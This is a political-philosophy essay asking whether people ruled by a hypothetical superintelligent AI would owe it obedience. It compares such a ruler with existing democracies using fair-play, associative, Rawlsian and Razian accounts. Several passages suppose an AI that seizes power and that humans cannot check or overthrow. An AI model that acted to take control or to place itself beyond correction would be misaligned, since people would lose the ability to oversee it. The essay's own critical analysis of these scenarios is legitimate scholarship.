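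The reply would fail if the ruler were a moral agent, meaning that it could have duties and be responsible for breaking them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises an argument by the philosopher Carissa Véliz that algorithms are not moral agents because they can't feel pleasure or pain. When Google's VisionAI turned out to be racist, people blamed those who designed and deployed it, not the algorithm. The example fairly describes how people treat existing software, but it is less clear that a moral agent must have feelings. We blame companies, which feel nothing, though perhaps only because people run them. A superintelligence that understood moral criticism and changed its conduct in response would be hard to regard as a faulty tool.

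If the ruler is a moral agent, Danaher's objection applies again. The ruler could hardly excuse itself by saying that no human can follow its reasons, because it could choose rules that people can understand, even if those rules worked slightly less well.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) presents a version of the objection that does not rely on the ruler's duties. It holds that legitimacy depends on whether the people subject to power can recognise it as rightfully exercised, which is close to Lazar's publicity requirement. People who lose a lottery can usually recognise the result as rightful because they understand how lotteries work. The subjects of an opaque ruler may be unable to recognise its power as rightful, whether or not it is a moral agent.

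*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) takes the stricter position that the chain of authorisation behind a public decision must end in a human being. It describes authorisation as "structurally a human relationship", so a chain that ends in an algorithm "has not been traced to anyone". This seems right for software that can't answer for what it does. But if a superintelligence were a moral agent, the chain would lead to someone, and a defender of this position would need another reason to require a human.

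### Made by the community, or brought up in it

On Dworkin's account, membership requires special and equal concern. A superintelligence that was a moral agent could owe its subjects this concern, and a benevolent one would show it. Its subjects could owe it concern in return only if it had a well-being, meaning that things could be good or bad for it. If it could suffer, or if it minded when people lied to it, they might owe it kindness and honesty.

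A ruler that cared about its subjects might still not be a fellow member of their community, because members have special duties to one another. A ruler that cared about everybody equally would care no more for its own subjects than for people across the border. Its makers could build it to put one people first, which would make it a better candidate for membership but would also give other peoples more reason to fear it.

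Being made by a community's members can't be what would make a superintelligence one of them. A town does not gain a citizen by building a clock. Parents do gain a family member by having a child, but a baby they adopt from abroad belongs to the family just as fully.

Being brought up by a community's members is a more plausible basis for membership. Developers train current language models on vast quantities of human writing, and a superintelligence built the same way might know a country's hymns, jokes and old quarrels better than any native. But a foreign historian might know them too without being a citizen. A child's upbringing gives her more than knowledge, because she and certain people come to regard each other as their own. And if learning from a community's writing were enough, a system trained on the world's libraries would belong to nearly every community that has books.

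Outsiders, including rulers, sometimes become members. George I came to Britain from Hanover in 1714 and spoke little English. In 1760 his great-grandson, George III, told Parliament that he gloried in the name of Briton. By then the family had lived among the British for two generations and depended on Parliament for money. A superintelligence could also live among a people for a long time, and they might grow fond of it, but it is much less likely to depend on them for money.

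### Oxen and dogs as fellow members

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that citizenship need not be limited to humans. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they propose that domesticated animals should be our co-citizens and that wild animals should have sovereignty over their own territory. Animals such as pigeons and squirrels, which live among us without being domesticated, should be residents but not citizens.

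In *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014) illustrate co-citizenship with Bill and Lou, two oxen who ploughed the fields of Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. When Lou injured his leg, Bill would not work with another ox. The college decided to turn them into hamburgers for its cafeteria, and then refused a nearby sanctuary's offer to take them at no cost. Kymlicka and Donaldson think this wronged the oxen as members of a shared society.

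Kymlicka and Donaldson argue from the history of domestication. Humans took these animals out of the wild, bred them to depend on us and put them to work as a caste. When people have brought others into a society as slaves, justice requires recognising the slaves and their descendants as full members, and Kymlicka and Donaldson think the same reasoning covers domesticated animals. They add that citizenship is feasible for these animals, though not for spitting cobras, because domestication depends on capacities for trust, communication and cooperation. Membership also gives animals duties, including a duty of civility, such as not biting people, and a duty to contribute in ways that suit them, as sheep might by grazing around solar panels.

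Valentini's *Canine Justice* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about dogs from the view that people owe justice to those they cooperate with. Dogs herd sheep, guide blind people, find drugs and keep lonely people company. One objection is that dogs never volunteered, so humans are simply exploiting them. Valentini replies by imagining a society so remote that its workers can't leave and must accept whatever jobs they are offered. These workers are exploited if the terms are unfair, but under just terms they would be genuine cooperators, even though they couldn't leave. On Valentini's view, if a superintelligence ruled the whole planet, its subjects' inability to leave would not stop them from being cooperators with a claim to fair terms.

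It is less clear that the ruler would have such a claim. Valentini thinks it would be absurd to owe justice to her computer, however much she works with it, because most people don't think anyone owes moral concern to a computer. She notes that Mark Coeckelbergh disagrees and extends justice even to plants and robots. On Valentini's view, then, a superintelligence that did a great deal of useful work would not be a fellow cooperator unless it also mattered morally in its own right.

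Critics doubt that animals can be citizens. In *Do Animals Need Citizenship?*, Edmundson (2014) raises the objection that citizens are mutually accountable equals, whereas animals can do harm but not wrong. It is odd to give a cat a duty if nobody could blame her for breaking it. A review of *Zoopolis* in Books and Ideas also objects that animals lack the responsibility, accountability and liberty of citizens. Edmundson adds that, on this theory, a cooperative Bostonian who has lived in London for years has no moral right to become British, and asks why a Boston terrier should have one.

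He also suggests that duties to animals could come directly from other relationships, since pets are members of the family and farm animals are often co-workers. "Co-workers" seems the most natural description of Bill and Lou. His suggestion implies that humans and animals can be members of the same group without being fellow citizens, and a superintelligence might similarly be a valued colleague without being a fellow citizen.

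Unlike an animal, a superintelligence would presumably understand an accusation. But as a ruler, it might still not be accountable, because nobody could make it answer one.

### When humans are the weaker party

In the animal debate, humans hold the power. Kymlicka and Donaldson admit that co-citizenship with animals depends on human good will, since animals can't vote, debate or rebel. Green Mountain College described its oxen Bill and Lou as members of a community "of care and respect", then claimed that moving to a sanctuary would be so stressful that they would be better off dead. Humans under a superintelligence could speak for themselves, but they would otherwise be in the oxen's position, because the ruler would decide whether to listen.

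In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among us but were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that we should treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us. If he is right, a superintelligence would owe us gentleness at most, and could not be our partner in a scheme of fair play. But if claims to justice depend on the ability to retaliate, babies and people with severe disabilities would seem to have none. Those who reject Hume's view for that reason can hold that a superintelligent ruler would owe us fair terms.

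The animal theories are mostly about what the strong owe the weak, so they support a superintelligence's duties to people better than people's duties to it. We teach dogs not to jump up at visitors for everyone's sake, but hardly anyone thinks a dog wrongs us if it forgets. Humans, unlike dogs, can do wrong, so they could have a duty of civility. That duty would cover noise at night and fouling the beach, but it would not obviously include obeying whatever the stronger party decided.

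Going along with the stronger party's rules would not show that people accepted its authority. *Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy* questions whether animals' acquiescence in a group's norms involves the kind of intention that confers legitimacy. People can have that intention, but it may be hard to tell from habit or resignation when they can't resist their ruler.

Kymlicka and Donaldson propose letting domesticated animals try "partial exits" from human society. They expect that most horses would choose to spend less time with us and that many dogs would choose to spend more. A superintelligence could let some towns govern themselves and see who moved there. If most of those who moved came back, their obedience would look more like acceptance.

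### Kind masters

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that once computers took control, "they might decide to keep us as pets" if we were lucky. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster even if the computers were kind. He relies on Pettit's view that people are unfree, or dominated, whenever someone could interfere with them without being forced to take account of what they see as their interests. A dog allowed to roam the house is still a pet, because its owner can end that freedom at any time.

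Sparrow considers a superintelligence that asks people what they want and then carries it out. He argues that power is compatible with freedom only if people can check it when its reasons fail to convince them, ultimately by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could presumably prevent that. Guaranteeing that it would never want to harm us would not be enough, because it could still do so if it wanted to. People would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose this limit on a superintelligence, and wonders whether a system limited in this way would be a genuine agent.

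This standard may be too strict, since any fifty of a woman's neighbours could break down her door if they all wanted to, and she is not their pet. But the neighbours would have to agree, and other people would probably try to stop them. A superintelligence would need nobody's agreement, and there might be nobody able to stop it, so the objection is weaker when the ruler is a superintelligence.

Pettit's test for domination is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow thinks people would fail this test with a superintelligence, because they would pander to it as cats and dogs do to their owners.

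Unequal power does not rule out every form of fellowship, though. Under early Roman law, a father had the power of life and death even over his adult sons. They were still a family, and a son could love his father and owe him care in old age, but he could not call him to account as an equal. People and a superintelligence might have a similar relationship, with real concern on both sides. They could not share citizenship as Edmundson describes it, which holds between mutually accountable equals. Dworkin's later argument for obedience would not apply either, because it requires citizens to be vulnerable to one another's decisions, and the ruler would not be vulnerable to anyone's.

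Some philosophers are more hopeful about equality across species. Justice Everywhere's *Relational equality and the status of animals* calls it premature to deny that humans and animals can have relations of equality, even if animals can't understand that someone is treating them as inferiors. *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination* applies the republican tradition that Sparrow relies on to animals, emphasizing liberty and fraternity. If people could live with dogs without dominating them, perhaps a superintelligence could do the same with people. But dogs are protected from their owners by other humans, who report cruelty and enforce the law against it. A superintelligence might need other superintelligences to keep it in check, and people would then depend on the good will of those other superintelligences.

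Sparrow allows that perhaps people should agree to become an AI's pets if the alternative were bad enough. Such an agreement might be wise, but it would not make them the AI's fellow citizens.

### The ruler philosophers have discussed longest

Philosophers have thought about one kind of nonhuman ruler, a god, for more than two thousand years. Aristotle held that people can't be friends with a god because the distance between them is too great. Thomas Aquinas thought people could be friends with God because God shares his own happiness with them. If Aquinas is right, inequality need not prevent fellowship, provided the stronger party chooses to share something of its own.

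In *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002), the philosopher Mark Murphy argues that God's perfection does not imply that people must obey God, though many people, including some atheists, assume that we must if God exists. Authority, in Murphy's sense, requires that a command itself give people a decisive reason to do as it says.

The argument considers God's perfections one at a time. Because God knows everything, his word is perfect evidence of what people already have reason to do. If he tells a farmer not to dig in the east field, she has good reason not to, but an infallible geologist could give her the same reason without having any authority over her. Because God is all-powerful, he can punish disobedience, but so can a gunman, who has no authority either. Because God is perfectly good, he will not command anything wicked, but neither will a saint, and strangers have no duty to obey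 a saint.

Murphy concludes that people have decisive reason to submit to God's rule, but that they are under his authority only insofar as they have chosen to let God's decisions take the place of their own.

Some theists would answer that God has authority because he created us. Locke wrote that human beings are God's property because they are his workmanship. Even if this argument justifies God's authority, it would not justify a superintelligence's, because people would have made the superintelligence and so, on Locke's reasoning, would own it.

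If perfect knowledge and goodness are not enough for authority, the lesser knowledge and goodness of a superintelligence can't be enough either. People would also have weaker reasons to submit to it than Murphy thinks they have to submit to God, because it could make mistakes and they might lose something valuable by no longer governing themselves. They could submit on some matters, such as water and medicine, and not on others. On Murphy's view, a good reason to submit does not create authority until people actually submit, just as a surgeon may not operate on a patient who has every reason to agree but hasn't.

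## Are citizens of existing states any more bound than the subjects of an AI ruler?

Few Danes or Canadians have ever chosen to let their parliament's decisions take the place of their own. If authority exists only over people who have submitted in this way, as Murphy thinks, a parliament may have little more of it than a superintelligence would. A defender of the superintelligence could turn this comparison into a general argument:

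1. The citizens of existing states have no fair-play or associative duty to obey the law.
2. If they have none, a nonhuman ruler whose subjects also have none is no worse in this respect than the governments people live under now.
3. So the lack of such a duty is no special objection to a nonhuman ruler.

Volkov thinks the standards for human governments apply to algorithms with somewhat less force. On the parity argument, by contrast, the standards are the same for both, and human governments fail them too. That shared failure is no reason to reject an AI ruler in particular, but it is no reason to accept one either.

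### The case against existing states

Philosophical anarchists argue in two ways that citizens of existing states have no general duty to obey. In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), Robert Paul Wolff argued that everyone has a primary obligation to be autonomous, and that nobody can meet it while accepting someone else's right to be obeyed. He allowed one exception, a direct democracy in which every citizen approves every law. If Wolff is right, a Danish voter is no more bound to obey than the subject of a superintelligence. But a promise to help a friend move house on Saturday also stops me from deciding afresh on Saturday, and making such a promise is not wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this problem leads even Simmons to call Wolff's argument a "failed attempt".

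Simmons defends a less sweeping anarchism. He thinks a state could have a right to its citizens' obedience, perhaps if it were an ideally free and just democracy founded on a real contract, but that existing states have no such right. He also objects that fair-play arguments suit small ventures better than states. In a small venture, much of our sense that people must do their part comes from their dealings with one another and the reliance that grows out of them. Millions of strangers divided by region, class and race have no such dealings. He makes a similar objection to some associative theories. People's commitments and expectations are mostly local, so a woman in Bergen may owe something to the families in her building, but it is hard to see how she came to owe the same to everyone in Norway.

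Simmons also doesn't think that feeling obligated makes someone obligated. A wife may feel that she must serve her husband's every need, and a brainwashed prisoner may feel loyal to his tormentors. Building his whole identity on being a citizen of the Third Reich did not give a man a duty to reveal where Jews were hiding.

These examples are a good reply to anyone who infers a duty from the feeling of having one. The objection about size is less decisive. A city's metro passengers are strangers too, yet someone who jumps the turnstile still seems to take advantage of those who pay. Simmons could answer that the fare-dodger chose to ride, but then the obstacle to obligation is the lack of acceptance, not the number of people.

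Michael Huemer's *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013) reaches a more radical conclusion, that private agencies and arbitrators should replace the state. Cato Unbound's *Moral Philosophy, Obligation, and Some Concerns* (2013) explains that Huemer divides political authority into legitimacy and political obligation, a duty to obey the government even where nobody would have to obey a private person who gave the same order. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Natural Duties and Political Authority* (2013) reports that he examines arguments from contract, democracy, good consequences and fairness, and rejects them all. His test is the same for every ruler, so a superintelligence and the Danish parliament would each need some special reason why people must obey them when they need not obey a neighbour.

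Huemer's case covers only half of what the parity argument needs, because his list does not include membership. In a 2013 Econlib discussion of the book, a reader asked him whether he had considered addressing Dworkin's and Horton's associative accounts. Showing that citizens have neither a fair-play nor an associative duty requires Simmons's objections as well as Huemer's.

It is unclear how many philosophers accept the anarchist conclusion. According to a 2014 post attacking the idea of democratic authority on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the dominant view is now that some governments are legitimate but none has authority over more than a few of its citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports only that sceptics have become prominent.

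### Condition by condition

Existing states fail some conditions for obligation that do not depend on who rules. If a person must willingly accept open benefits before she owes anything for them, most Danes owe nothing now and would owe nothing after a superintelligence took over. If associative obligations require intimacy, Danes fail that condition too, because most of Denmark's six million people are strangers to one another and would remain so under the new ruler. If it governed the whole planet, the ties among its subjects would be even weaker.

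Other conditions depend on the ruler. In a democracy, fellow citizens pay the taxes, staff the hospitals and mostly leave one another alone, so they produce much of what each of them enjoys. This remains true in the coordinator case, but in the provider case the ruler's machines produce nearly all of what subjects enjoy. Citizens of a democracy also make their own law, if only through representatives. Someone whose party has lost every election of her lifetime may doubt this, but she can still vote, stand for office and campaign to amend the constitution, while a subject of the superintelligence can at most hope that it listens to her.

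| Condition | Existing democracy | Superintelligence as coordinator | Superintelligence as provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| People willingly accept the benefits as the fruits of cooperation | Few do | Few do | There is little cooperation to accept |
| Members know and care about one another personally | No | No | No |
| Fellow citizens produce the benefits | Largely | Largely | Hardly at all |
| Members make the law | Through representatives | No | No |
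| The law shows equal concern | Sometimes | Probably | Probably |

Only the last row favours the ruler.

Citizens of existing states and subjects of an AI ruler both fail Simmons's demands for acceptance and a conscious sense of cooperation, so by his standard neither group has a duty to obey. If that standard is too strict, however, only the citizens could have one. Klosko thinks it is too strict, and Dworkin rejects the demand for intimacy. On their views many citizens of decent democracies do have a duty to obey, so the first step of the parity argument is false.

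The argument therefore persuades only people who already agree with Simmons about acceptance and attachment, and even they have a reason to distinguish the two regimes. A democracy could come closer to Simmons's ideal through reforms such as asking each citizen for real consent. A superintelligence could also ask for consent, but it couldn't let its subjects make the law and remain their ruler.

### All or nothing, or by degrees

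If a duty to obey the law is all or nothing, the differences in the table don't matter to the parity argument. A state that meets three of five conditions has no more right to obedience than a state that meets one.

Many philosophers, however, think the duty varies. Raz calls the law's authority piecemeal, and Simmons scales burdens to benefits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Klosko bases the core of political obligation on fairness and supplements it with natural duties and the common good, so the resulting duties differ in strength. A critic of Huemer at Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2013) similarly argues that a state that is very good at some essential tasks might keep its right to rule even if some of its laws in other areas are unjustified.

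Suppose a country has a hundred laws and fair play gives its citizens a reason to obey sixty of them. If a superintelligence became the coordinator and kept the same laws, fair play would still cover about sixty. If it became the provider, fair play might cover only ten, mostly about noise, queues and beaches. If people have an additional reason to obey laws they made as members, a democracy's citizens would also be more bound than the coordinator's subjects. Since citizens of existing states would also lack a complete duty to obey, its absence would be no special objection to the superintelligence, but a much smaller duty would be.

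Simmons objects that combining several principles yields little more than a list of reasons that sometimes apply, and anarchists never denied that such reasons exist. He may be right that such a list does not amount to political obligation, but a citizen with sixty reasons on her list still has more moral reason to comply than a subject with ten.

Citizens of existing states aren't always more bound than the subjects of an AI ruler would be. People whom a dictator robs and imprisons may have no obligation to obey his law, while the subjects of a fair AI coordinator would owe one another a good deal.

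### Justified, but with no right to obedience

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, argues that philosophers often confuse two ways of judging a state. For Simmons, justifying a state means showing that some realizable type of state is morally permissible on balance and better than any feasible way of living without one. This answers the anarchist who thinks all states are immoral or worse than having none. A particular state's legitimacy, which for Simmons includes a right to be obeyed, depends on its actual history with the people it rules.

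Simmons draws the distinction from Locke and finds it in Nozick too. Nozick argued that a minimal state, which protects people and does little else, could arise without violating anyone's rights. This does not show that any particular state did arise in this way. On Simmons's reading of Nozick, a minimal state imposed on a people entirely by force would have no greater right to enforce justice than a group of its own subjects would, even if it protected everybody.

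A superintelligence that seized power and then governed very well would be in this position. Its rule might be an excellent *kind* of government, and it could rightly stop a murder, as any bystander could. But it would have no special right to fine the resident for watering her lawn on a Tuesday, and she would have no duty to obey it. If some of her neighbours had freely consented to its rule, it could be legitimate over them but not over her.

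It might also be hard to justify installing the ruler. Simmons distinguishes showing that an arrangement is permissible from showing that it is the best one available. A superintelligence that improved on anarchy might still be worse than a decent democracy, and people who already had a democracy could reasonably ask for the stronger justification. Simmons also agrees with Locke that people would be better off with no state than under a cruel tyrant whom nobody can challenge. Nobody could challenge a superintelligence either, so the case for installing one would depend on its never becoming cruel. We can assume this of a hypothetical benevolent ruler, but people deciding whether to install a real one could not.

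Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, apply a similar distinction to software that helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or bail. They think that accuracy, expertise, efficiency and fairness are relevant to how well people use power, but that these qualities don't explain why anyone is entitled to it. Public approval doesn't explain it either, since people thought well of Enron until they learned of its misconduct. Stone and Mittelstadt add that people grow reluctant to question an institution as it becomes part of their daily lives. A ruler that ran the water supply, clinics and schools would benefit from this reluctance.

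Perhaps a ruler doesn't need a right to obedience. Allen Buchanan argues that it doesn't matter whether a state can create binding obligations, as long as it is morally justified in wielding power. *Farewell to Political Obligation* likewise defends a conception of legitimacy that doesn't require subjects to have a duty to obey. On such views, a good superintelligence could have all the moral standing a ruler needs.

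Carl Fox replies to Buchanan that obligation matters a great deal. He argues that a just state must be able to get people to follow its rules, and that it stays stable only if a significant proportion of its citizens are bound by a principle of obedience to just states. This argument is much weaker for a ruler that can detect every violation. Fox's other reason is that individuals have to relate in the right way to whatever justifies their state. That reason doesn't depend on the state's weakness, so it could apply just as strongly to a superintelligence.

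### What people would owe anyway

Philosophical anarchists still accept moral limits on what people may do. Simmons holds that people should drop any presumption in favour of obedience and decide case by case whether to obey. He also thinks it is wrong to undermine the useful work of decent states. Political anarchists, by contrast, want to oppose states and if possible destroy them.

Without fair-play or associative duties, subjects of a superintelligence would still have to refrain from assault and theft. They would also have to drive on the same side of the road as everyone else, because doing otherwise could kill someone, and keep their promises, including any promise to obey.

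The resident would also have a reason to leave her sprinkler off whenever the ruler's superior knowledge made its ban good evidence that watering did harm. She would lose this reason if she learned that the ruler had just neglected to repeal the ban.

Some of the reasons people have for cooperating with human governments would weaken under an AI ruler. A man who lies to a tax inspector deceives a person, and one who struggles with a police officer may hurt her. If the inspector were a program that nobody could wrong, any victim of the lie would have to be someone else, perhaps the other taxpayers. In the provider case, where the ruler doesn't need the money, the lie might not wrong anyone.

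Horton doubts that people can give up the idea of political obligation and otherwise live much as before. He argues that philosophical anarchists must either explain how we may still speak of "our" government or accept a thorough rethinking of political relations. If he is right, the parity argument requires a change from citizens of democracies that it doesn't require from the superintelligence's subjects, who may never have thought of the ruler as theirs.

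### Rawls's natural duty to support just institutions

By the time of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls had given up on fair play as the basis of a general duty and turned to a natural duty to support just institutions. This duty, as Klosko quotes it, has two parts. People must comply with and do their share in just institutions that "exist and apply to us". Where there are none, people must help to establish them, at least if this requires little sacrifice.

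Rawls defends natural duties by asking what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. They would choose a duty to help others in need, because help usually benefits the recipient far more than it burdens the giver. They would also choose a duty to uphold just institutions, since nobody can pursue a plan of life without order and secure rights.

Rawls's duty to support just institutions doesn't require the ruler to be a participant or a member. Under fair play, whether the resident is bound by the ban depends on who saved the water. Under Dworkin's theory it depends on whose law the ban is, and under Rawls's it depends on whether the institutions that produced the ban are just. If justice required only fair courts, secure rights and a fair distribution of goods, a superintelligence could provide it, even where its machines produced every benefit.

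But Rawls counts the right to vote and to hold public office among the basic liberties, so he would not call a state without elections just. Later theorists described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy make the connection with democracy explicit. Thomas Christiano argues that because people are biased and fallible and disagree about justice, they can be sure that the law treats them as equals only if they have an equal say in making it. Anna Stilz requires that everyone whom the law coerces have a voice in the procedure that makes it. A superintelligence might be far less biased than any voter, but its subjects would still disagree with one another and sometimes with it, and those who lost the argument couldn't say that their opinion had counted as much as anyone else's.

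If Christiano or Stilz is right, the parity argument fails even if Simmons has refuted the arguments from fair play and membership. Danes would then have a natural duty to obey their law that the superintelligence's subjects would lack. Huemer is among those who reject these democratic arguments.

Klosko raises a different difficulty. Rawls limits the burden of establishing just institutions but not the burden of complying with existing ones, which may include conscription. Klosko argues that people choosing principles in their own interest would accept such a burden only for institutions that supply them with the essentials of a decent life. The duty would then hold between those who receive these benefits and the fellow citizens who provide them, which would make it a duty of fair play. If he is right, the natural duty could not support heavy demands in the provider case, though it might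 still support light ones.

### Why this ruler in particular?

Rawls's natural duty to support just institutions faces the problem of particularity, since a just state elsewhere deserves the same support as one's own. Rawls answers that people owe compliance only to institutions that apply to them. Simmons replies that an institution can't apply to people in the relevant sense just by claiming them. Suppose a fair chess federation announces that its rules and fees now apply to everyone whose surname begins with M. Mrs Madsen owes it nothing unless she joined or accepted benefits from it. If she did, her consent or the benefits create the obligation, and the natural duty adds little.

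The Stanford Encyclopedia surveys several replies from defenders of the natural duty. Jeremy Waldron argues that people who live close together deal with each other often and intensely, so they need a common set of rules more urgently than people on different continents do. Wellman argues that someone who follows her own view of justice while everybody around her defers to the law takes unfair advantage of them. Stilz holds that justice is a way of treating the people one deals with, not a result to bring about wherever one can do so most efficiently, and that a citizen of a liberal democracy treats those people justly by following their common law.

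Much of the objection disappears under a single world ruler. The resident can't ask why she should support her own institutions rather than Sweden's, because they are the same. Dobos's tax evader, who sends his money to a poor country, would also have a weaker excuse, since a competent ruler would already have sent money where people needed it most.

Simmons anticipated a case like this one, granting that if only our own state were just, a general duty of justice might give us a reason to support it alone. But he thinks we don't normally take our political obligations to depend on whether another just state appears or disappears. If a second superintelligence founded an equally just colony on the Moon, the resident's duty of justice would give her the same kind of reason to support that one. So the duty is not special in the way Simmons requires, even while there is only one ruler to support.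 This defect seems much less troubling under a single ruler. Particularity matters in practice mainly because states compete for taxes, soldiers and loyalty, which one ruler of the whole world would not have to do. The objection would return in full if several superintelligences divided the planet between them.

Another of Simmons's arguments would apply even to a single world ruler. Suppose a liberal democracy forcibly annexes a neighbouring liberal democracy and gives its people full citizenship. On a theory like Stilz's, he says, the conquered people would immediately owe the conqueror obedience, which he finds absurd. A superintelligence that took over the world would in effect annex every country at once. If its institutions were just and its subjects' duty depended only on that, they would owe it obedience before it had done anything for them. A fair-play theory at least delays the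 duty until people have received some benefit.

### Helping people do what they already have reason to do

On Raz's view, authority requires neither cooperation nor membership, and an elected parliament has no automatic advantage. He thinks an authority's job is to mediate between people and the reasons that already apply to them. Normally, someone has authority over me if I would act better on those reasons by following their instructions than by deciding for myself. The resident has reasons to avoid wasting water and harming farmers. If she would avoid both more reliably by following the water board's rules than by using her own judgement, the board has authority over her on that subject.

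A retired hydrologist who lives next door might know the river better than the board does, so the board would have less authority over him. This is one reason Raz thinks the law's authority is piecemeal. A superintelligence would know the river better than the hydrologist, so its authority over him would not be reduced in this way. Raz's view could therefore give a nonhuman ruler more authority than any existing state has, over more people and on more subjects. It would not extend to matters on which Raz thinks deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, and many people would include the choice of a career or a husband among them.

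In *Just 'Cause You're Smarter Than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to Tell Me What to Do*, the legal philosopher Kenneth Himma rejects Raz's principle both as a reason for an individual to accept authority and as a test of whether a state is legitimate. His title expresses what many people would feel about a superintelligence. If I ignore a financial adviser who knows much better than I do how to invest my savings, I am only being foolish. Raz could answer that foolishness is a serious failing when other people's water is at stake. But the resident who ignores the ban is still only failing to act on her reasons to avoid waste and harm, and if she wrongs anybody, it is the farmers downstream and not the ruler.
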